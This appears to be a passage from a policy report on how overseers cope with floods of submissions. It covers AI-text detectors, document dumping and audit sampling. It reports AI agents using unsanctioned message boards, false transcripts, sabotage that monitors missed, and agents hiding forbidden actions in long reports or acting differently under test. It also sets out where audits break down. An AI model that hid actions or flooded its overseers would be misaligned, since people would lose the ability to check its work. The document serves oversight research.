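Agencies no longer need a specialised product to detect AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose LLMs who had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written ones, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so checking 20,000 of similar length would cost about $540.

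These results may not hold for the next model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLMs rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 original abstracts as AI-written, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5 percent for GPT-5 to 79.8 percent for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

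Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained on output from Meta's earlier models caught 3.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, probably because the new model used a different vocabulary. Running 23 detectors together, one for each LLM, caught almost all LLM rewrites but also wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of human-written abstracts.

Rewritten abstracts are harder to recognise than text an AI has written from scratch, and Pangram has since retired the tested version. Even so, a sender trying to evade detection could run a few letters through a commercial detector first and choose whichever LLM's letters passed. A detector's average accuracy across many LLMs is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against such a sender.

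### What a flag is worth

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and AI wrote 10 percent of them. A detector that catches 95 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text will flag 1,900 AI comments and 180 human ones. About 91 percent of the flags are correct, but 180 people come under suspicion for comments they wrote themselves. The table compares this with two other cases.

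| Case | AI-written comments | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote 10%; detector catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 180 | 91% |
| AI wrote 1%; same detector | 200 | 190 | 198 | 49% |
| AI wrote 10%; detector catches 20% and wrongly flags 0.02% | 2,000 | 400 | 4 | 99% |

If AI text is rare, about half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector is just as accurate. The last row roughly matches Pangram's performance on Muse-Glimmer. Almost every flag in that row is correct, but an agency that assumed its detector caught 95 percent of AI-written comments would estimate about 420 of them instead of 2,000.

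A correct flag also isn't evidence of fraud. Suppose residents used a chatbot to write 1,500 of the 2,000 AI-written comments in the first case, and a campaign sent the other 500 in the names of people who knew nothing about it. Only 475 of the 2,080 flagged comments, or 23 percent, would be fraudulent. The detector would have been useless against the advertising firm that stole names in 2017, because the firm didn't need AI to write the comments.

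Ordinary people use AI to write for many purposes. In a July 2026 snapshot of the web, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Brookings points out that US law requires a commenter to be a "person", and a person can submit a comment regardless of who or what drafted it. Political Wire quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated. Such a system could exclude comments from the people who most need help with writing.

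Partial use of AI makes the labels harder to interpret. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged very few essays when only an "AI" verdict counted. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted GPTZero's lower-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false flags increased about tenfold.

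Desai and colleagues offer a possible improvement by asking LLMs to judge who supplied a document's ideas as well as who wrote its sentences. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas in 99 percent of the documents where an AI had written or edited the prose. An agency could use this to avoid penalising someone who only wanted help with phrasing. But it could still penalise a resident who asks a chatbot for reasons to oppose a rule, agrees with them and sends them in, even though that resident genuinely opposes the rule.

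### AI text in real comments

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a 2026 test in which the institute, a think tank in Washington, ran Pangram on all 144 comments in two FCC proceedings. One concerned the replacement of old telephone networks and the other the licensing of satellites. Pangram classified 131 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 had some signs of AI. (Claude wrote the post that announced these results, as the institute cheerfully disclosed.)

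One of the 11 came from Embratel, a satellite company. The sections on the company's background and foreign ownership scored below 4 percent on Pangram's scale of AI assistance, while several later sections with more routine arguments scored above 50 percent. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core and used AI for the formulaic parts, which would be no more suspicious than using a template.

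The test is reassuring about ordinary filings by companies and trade groups. It is much less informative about flooding, because neither proceeding had attracted a mass campaign, as the institute acknowledges. Pangram could also have missed some AI text.

In 2023, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, published a proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrency. It has 44,821 posted comments, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written submissions were "spamming" the agency. GAO found that AI-written comments made it harder for the IRS to identify duplicates.

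The officials also said they had no way to identify comments written with AI. GAO's evidence of AI use therefore comes largely from people who volunteered it, and nobody knows how many of the 44,821 comments an AI wrote. The IRS does have software that finds near-identical comments, but had used it on only about five proposed regulations, partly because loading the comments takes time.

GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy on mass and AI-written comments. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, refused, saying its guidelines reflected long experience and were deliberately flexible. Its case is reasonable so far, since officials said they had enough staff and the volume had not substantially delayed the rule. They also believe the law requires them to consider every unique comment, whether or not an AI wrote it. If they are right, they could learn something about the surge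 by detecting AI text, but they would still have to read as many comments.

### Who meant to obstruct?

Even a thorough investigation may not establish what the people behind a flood intended. In the net neutrality case, an industry group hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired the advertising firm. The attorney general found that the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies behind it had direct knowledge of the fraud. The firms that fabricated people's consent were apparently trying to meet their contractual targets. They deceived the FCC, but may not have cared whether its staff could keep up with the comments.

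Overseers can also see an attack where there was none. On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver asked television viewers to send the FCC comments supporting net neutrality, and the agency's comment system broke down. The FCC blamed a deliberate attempt to overload the system with traffic. Fifteen months later its inspector general rejected that explanation, according to Fortune (2018). PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the likely causes were a "flash crowd" of viewers and flaws in the system's design.

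When a company hands over documents that an investigator demanded, the investigator knows who sent them. The company may have used software to gather them, which is normal. It is harder to tell whether the company chose the contents, order or timing to obstruct the investigation, because the usual signs are all ambiguous.

A low share of relevant documents is the easiest sign to measure. An investigator who reads 400 randomly chosen documents and finds eight relevant ones can estimate that between 1 and 4 percent of the whole delivery is relevant. The company might have padded the delivery, but it's also possible that the request was broad, that the company's lawyers feared a penalty for leaving something out, or that the company kept related files together, as Meta did. The investigator learns more by comparing the share with those in the company's earlier deliveries or in a competitor's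 response to the same request.

A company that hands over documents without an index is more suspicious if it has one and withholds it, as the tobacco companies did in the Minnesota case. But many companies have never indexed their email, and an AI developer may have no guide to its agents' transcripts because nobody has read them. A lawyer's private index can also reveal legal strategy, which gives an honest company a reason to withhold it.

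Late delivery can be deliberate, but it can also happen because checking a large collection for private or legally protected information takes time, or because contractors make mistakes. The date a company collected a document is better evidence than the date it delivered the document, because a long gap between the two needs explaining. The date of the request also matters, as it did in the Meta case, because the company may have had no reason to hand over the document earlier.

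A very large response to a narrow request is suspicious. A regulator who asks for the results of one safety test and receives every file from the team that ran it has reason to wonder why, though the company might reply that the results make no sense without the rest. With AI agents, even a precise request can return an enormous amount of text. And a regulator who asks for "all documents relating to safety" should expect to receive a lot of them.

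Several signs together are stronger evidence of deliberate flooding than one, but less so when they share an innocent cause. A company with chaotic files, for example, would probably deliver late, without an index, and with too much irrelevant material. Suppose 5 percent of companies under investigation flood on purpose, and each of the four signs is twice as common among them as among honest companies. If the signs were independent, finding all four would multiply the odds of deliberate flooding by 16, from 1 to 19 up to 16 to 19, a probability of about 46 percent. If the four signs amounted to only one independent piece of evidence, the probability would be just under 10 percent.

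Investigators can give an AI agent the same task many times, which they cannot do with a company. In some runs, the agent would have a mistake or forbidden action to conceal. If its reports were longer only in those runs, that would be evidence of adversarial flooding. However, an agent that runs into trouble also has more to report, and one that recognises the test may behave differently than it does at work.

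## What can auditors do about flooding?

Auditors who can't read everything can read a sample, make the sender organise the material, have software read it, or limit how much arrives. Overseers already use all four methods to handle ordinary volume, but the methods are less reliable against a sender who knows which one to expect.

### Random samples

An auditor can work out in advance how large a random sample has to be. Suppose a fraction *p* of the items are relevant. The chance that one randomly chosen item is irrelevant is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all irrelevant is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one relevant item, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

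*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

US food inspectors plan their tests the same way, using a table in FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). If 1 percent of the items are relevant, the auditor needs to check 299. If the sender adds nine irrelevant items for every original one, the relevant share falls to 0.1 percent and the auditor needs to check 2,995. At ten minutes an item, the work grows from 50 hours to 499.

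If 1 percent of transcripts are relevant, a random sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether there are a hundred thousand transcripts or ten million. Sampling therefore suits problems that recur, such as an AI agent that cheats in one run out of every hundred. It is a very poor way to find a single memo, because an auditor would have to read 950,000 of a million documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

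A clean sample can also leave many problems undetected. An auditor who reads 299 of a million transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent contain a problem, but that could still be nearly 10,000 transcripts.

### Narrow requests and sampling by risk

Auditors can limit flooding by requesting specific documents. If an auditor asks for the results of one safety test and the emails in which staff discussed them, the company's million other documents fall outside the request and never reach the auditor. Padding can still hinder the auditor, but only if it falls within the request.

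Auditors may find it hard to know what to ask for, and insiders can help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives an example in its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A whistleblower explained a set of complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff write subpoenas and targeted requests. The SEC says this saved significant staff time.

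An auditor without an insider can sample where problems are most likely. Suppose an AI developer has a million transcripts of its agents' work, something went wrong in 1,000 of them, and 800 of those come from the 10,000 runs in which the agent had access to passwords. In that group, 8 percent of transcripts record a problem, so a random sample of 36 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the agents then completed nine million more routine tasks without incident, the auditor would still need only 36. A random sample of the whole collection would have to grow from 2,995 to about 30,000 to give the same chance.

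Financial auditors design their samples on the same principle. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), a better-designed sample can serve the same purpose with fewer items.

This approach depends on the auditor guessing correctly where the risk lies. In the example, 200 of the bad runs are outside the group, and an auditor who sampled only within it would never see them. A company that learned the criteria could also move risky work outside the group. Auditors can reduce both dangers by keeping their criteria private and spending some of their time on a random sample of everything else, though dilution still weakens the random sample.

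### Making the sender organise the material

Overseers with legal powers can make the sender do some of the sorting and summarizing. Discovery rules already require companies to hand over documents in some kind of order. A regulator could go further and demand an index, along with a short summary that a named executive certifies as accurate and complete.

Certification gives the auditor a specific claim to test, though it doesn't shorten the underlying records. A company that sends a million documents without comment has made no claim about what they show. If its chief executive has signed a statement that no safety test failed, a single failed test in the files proves the statement false. *Flow-by-Flow* points to a precedent in the courts, where a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal and factual claims have support.

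METR used a milder version when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that its test results were not misleading. A checklist takes far less time to read than the records behind it. But the answers came from OpenAI, so their reliability depended on the company's honesty and its knowledge of its own systems.

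Page limits act directly on qualitative flooding, and courts already apply them to appeal briefs. However, a sender can respond by packing the same content into fewer, denser pages, which is easy with a language model. Patent applicants have made similar adjustments. Naito cites research finding that after the European Patent Office introduced fees in 2008 for applications with too many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where length cost them almost nothing, they wrote longer and longer descriptions for two decades. A page limit also gives the sender an excuse for leaving things out, so an auditor who imposes one still needs access to the full records.

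To deter a sender from delivering unusable material, a penalty has to outweigh the sender's gain, even after accounting for the chance of going unpunished. If sending an opponent unsorted files is worth $10 million to a company, and judges punish one such delivery in five, the penalty must exceed $50 million. It may be easier to remove the benefit. If an evaluator's two-week review begins only once the records are searchable, and the developer can't release its model until the review is finished, a messy delivery mainly delays the developer's own release.

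Regulators who punish only omissions could make flooding worse. In Takáts's model of bank reporting, a large enough fine for failing to report led banks to report everything. A penalty for submitting more material than auditors can use would give companies a reason to submit less.

### Querying the records directly

An auditor who can search the full records doesn't have to trust the company's selection. Sampling also requires full access, because the formula above holds only if the auditor draws the sample at random from all the records. If the company draws the sample, it can leave out any record it chooses.

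METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows that audits depend heavily on the terms of access. OpenAI gave the investigators the fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they reported that their data might be incomplete. METR (2026) believes this greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI could have refused access, and it controlled the scope of the investigation. Almost all the data METR analysed came from one week in July, which OpenAI had defined as the relevant period. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after that week. An investigator with a legal right to the records could have followed the agents' activity before and after that week.

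Direct access takes a lot of work from both sides. The developer has to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, and the auditor needs engineers who can write the queries. It also fails if the search tools are poor, which was the news organisations' complaint about OpenAI's sandbox. It doesn't help when the records are false, as some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case were.

### What AI readers find and miss

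Lawyers have used software to sort documents for well over a decade, so legal document review provides some of the best evidence on how much a machine reader misses. Researchers in this field measure recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reader finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a test that the law firm Redgrave ran on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid industry records. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and judged 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, a generative AI tool achieved 88 percent recall and 29 percent precision. An older process, in which machine learning found candidates and junior lawyers made the final decision on each, achieved 64 percent recall and 39 percent precision.

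If those rates hold for the whole collection, it contained about 3,300 relevant documents. The AI tool would have selected about 10,000 documents, including 2,900 of the relevant ones, and missed the other 400 or so.

Cormack and Grossman argue that the comparison was unfair because only the older process had people filtering its results. Applying the same filter to the AI tool lowered its recall to 60 percent. Removing the filter from the older software raised its recall to 97 percent, but that software had selected about three-quarters of the collection. The junior lawyers had rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant. People who check only what a machine has selected can reject correct results but can't add the ones it missed.

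The expert may also have been wrong. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier comparisons of professional reviewers in which both reviewers selected only 16 to 35 percent of the documents that either one selected. When one archivist judged documents twice, the two sets of choices overlapped by 60 to 81 percent. A recall of 88 percent therefore means finding 88 percent of the documents that one expert would have chosen on one occasion.

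The same research suggests that dilution with mostly irrelevant documents adds little work for reviewers who use continuous active learning. In this method, software learns from each decision a reviewer makes and then presents the documents it considers most likely to be relevant. The reviewer can stop once relevant documents become rare, so the amount of work depends mainly on how many relevant documents there are. In a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, software-assisted review achieved a precision of 67 to 88 percent, even though no more than 1.5 percent of the emails were relevant to any of the topics.

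Padding is a bigger problem when it resembles the relevant documents. The test collection came from an archive of 1.4 million documents. Cormack and Grossman estimate that the review could take about ten times as much effort if the rest of the archive were equally rich in relevant material. A company could exploit this by handing over 20 drafts of every important memo. The drafts would all be real, and an investigator who skipped them might miss a revealing change.

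These results come from a single, heavily publicised case, which may have been in the training data of the AI tool's underlying model. The people who wrote the documents also had no reason to mislead a machine reader. Finding flaws can be much harder than sorting documents by subject. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI auditors did about as well as people or somewhat better on long research records, but individual human audits missed 74 percent of the planted flaws and the best AI model fully identified only 32 percent.

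### Checking the AI reader

An auditor who relies on an AI reader needs a way to find what it missed, and agreement among several readers is not enough. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers used people and language models to screen more than 1,100 publications for a literature review. All four original procedures passed over the same 209. A later run with a different setup picked out 13 of these, and the researchers reread them and decided that two should have gone forward for a closer look.

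Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that an auditor who examines only the items a filter selected can't put any useful limit on how much the filter missed, because the selected items would look exactly the same even if every rejected item were relevant. The auditor therefore has to sample the rejected items.

Suppose an AI reader selects 50,000 of a million documents and rejects the other 950,000. People confirm that 5,000 of the selected documents are relevant. An auditor then reads 299 random documents from the rejected pile and finds none that are relevant. With 95 percent confidence, less than 1 percent of that pile is relevant, but this could still be almost 9,500 documents. The AI may therefore have found only 5,000 of about 14,500 relevant documents, a recall of 34 percent. To show with the same confidence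 that the AI missed fewer than 95 documents, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 of the rejected ones and again find none that are relevant.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that no other method can do much better. To rule out *m* missed items in a rejected pile of *N*₀, any valid audit has to read a number of rejected items roughly proportional to *N*₀/*m*. If the company in the example added nine million irrelevant documents and the AI reader correctly rejected every one, the auditor's check would still take about ten times as long. With good software, dilution can have little effect on the search itself, but proving that the search was complete still gets harder as the pile grows.

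Auditors can partly avoid this by testing the reader on documents they already know to be relevant. If they mix 59 such documents into the collection and the reader finds all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 95 percent of documents of that kind, however large the collection is. But the test documents have to resemble the ones that matter, and the auditors may not know what those look like. Naito suggests a similar test for human reviewers, in which an institution occasionally inserts known errors to see whether its staff still notice them.

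Auditors can also use AI readers from more than one developer, because a reader built on the model under investigation may share that model's blind spots or, in the worst case, conceal the same information.

### Limits on what arrives

Overseers can also reduce the amount of material before anyone reads it. Governments responded explicitly in 56 percent of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 25 percent of the cases, added friction in 17 percent and redesigned the service in 15 percent. Most of these responses were small. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses from a public consultation, and South Korea introduced a service for verifying case numbers.

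Schmitz and colleagues think responses like these will usually be enough, because governments have controlled earlier surges in similar ways. That is plausible for surges from the general public, since a small fee or an hour of extra work deters many people. But the researchers did not measure whether the responses in their dataset worked. They also acknowledge that friction may not deter adversarial senders or make submissions shorter, and that some forms of it will become less effective as AI improves. For example, the picture puzzles websites use to block bots are no longer reliable.

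One recommendation is to use digital identity systems, which more than 100 jurisdictions already have in some form. A service that can identify its users can automatically limit how many requests each person makes. The SEC, for example, received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the 2025 fiscal year. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. A limit of 50 tips per person would have blocked nearly all of theirs and probably affected hardly anyone else.

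Limits on numbers encourage people to put more into each submission. Naito therefore proposes to charge for size as well, using only features that a computer can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. The institution divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field to get a ratio *x*. It then multiplies the ratios together, treating any ratio below 1 as 1:

*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

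The weights *w* reflect how much each feature adds to the reviewer's time. If all the weights are 1, an application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references scores 8. An application at or below the median on every feature scores 1. Setting the price doesn't require reading the submission, so it takes no reviewer time and doesn't depend on an AI system's judgment of the content.

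Under the full proposal, the institution also fixes the number of hours its reviewers spend each week. A submission that scores above a threshold, or that exceeds its sender's personal allowance, joins the queue only after the sender has spent time waiting. In Naito's example, the sender shows identification at an office and waits there for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other people.

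Naito presents the waiting room only as proof that such a system is possible and does not recommend it, partly because it would be hardest on people with disabilities and those who live far away. The waiting room also wouldn't stop anyone with enough at stake. If a submission is worth $10,000 to a company that can hire someone to wait for $30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours to deter the company.

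In Naito's simulation, which rests on assumed growth rates, adding pricing and per-person limits delayed overload from year five to year eight in the median case. The advantage disappears in most runs if senders learn to evade the pricing within about six years, and Naito thinks they might learn within one or two. The per-person limits are harder to evade, because a language model can rewrite a document to lower its score but can't create another verified person.

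RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes new forms of democratic participation, would rather make volume worthless than restrict it. Its *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes how a go-kart track in Sydney rallied its supporters during a planning dispute over a car park. With help from AI, the supporters sent the council 3,682 submissions, when its previous record was 800. The track's operator said the submissions totalled 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 23 hours, so if the operator's estimate was serious, the rest of the 45 days would have to go on recording and processing them.

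RadicalxChange recommends software that groups submissions by viewpoint and looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters that make the same point then count as one view, and a campaign would have to invent people with many different opinions to gain anything. This method suits a public consultation, where officials want to know what people think. It is much less suitable for a court, which has to decide every case, or for an incident line, where the most important report may be unlike any other.

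### How limits can silence honest people

Friction also deters honest people. Schmitz and colleagues warn that it falls hardest on people who are poor, vulnerable or less comfortable with computers. A $50 fee per tip would have cost the SEC's two most frequent tipsters $600,000, but the people who sent the other 15,000 tips would also have had to pay.

A limit per person is a particular problem for whistleblowers because it requires an identity check, and an employee who fears retaliation may not want to give a name. Some people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC in 2025 had suffered hardships because of their reporting. Naito suggests keeping only a pseudonymous link between an identity check and a submission. An independent body could check identities and pass on only the pseudonyms, though a frightened employee would still have to trust that body.

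Overseers can also act against proven abuse instead of charging everyone a fee in advance. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. This power covers award claims, not the tips themselves.

Suppose an AI regulator has time to read 1,000 reports a month. It receives 1,000 honest ones, ten of which describe something serious, and reads them all. Then someone starts sending 9,000 machine-written reports a month that look just like the honest ones. The table shows what the regulator can expect under three responses. It assumes that the regulator picks reports at random and that a fee deters 95 percent of the false reports and 30 percent of the honest ones.

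| Response | Reports received | Serious reports among them | Serious reports read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Charge a fee | 1,150 | 7 | about 6 |
| Close the channel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fee is far better than doing nothing, but the regulator still loses four of the ten serious reports, and it would lose all ten if it closed the channel. A company that fears reports from its own employees could therefore benefit from flooding a tip line, even if the regulator recognises every false report, provided that the regulator responds by making reports harder to send. A safer response is to keep a separate route for people who can show that they work, or have worked, at an AI company.

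### Matching defences to senders

Most members of the public who write to an overseer are honest and send very little, so a generous per-person limit and a structured form will inconvenience few of them. Fees are a last resort. Naito thinks a per-person limit would be hard to justify in court cases, because access to a court is a right, so judges have more reason to limit the length of filings than their number.

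Intake limits make little sense for developers. There are only a few of them, the overseer already knows who they are, and they can afford any fee. The overseer has often asked for the material, and refusing it would only leave the overseer with less information. Direct access combined with certified summaries is a better fit, since the auditor can read the summary, then search the records for anything that contradicts it. Both require legal powers or the developer's consent. Journalists usually have neither, and will have to rely more on insiders and AI readers.

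The operator of an AI system can limit the length of the system's reports while software separately records everything it does, so investigators still have a full record if something goes wrong. The operator can also have staff check the riskiest runs every day, along with a random sample of the rest. These controls don't rely on fees, which an AI system doesn't pay, or on training the system to write less, which can have side effects such as overconfident answers.

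The operator can also pause its agents when the review queue is full, which outside overseers can't do with the public. Pausing slows the work, so companies in a hurry will be reluctant to do it. If staff can properly check 400 risky runs a day and the operator allows 10,000, it has chosen to let 96 percent of them be checked only by software or not at all.
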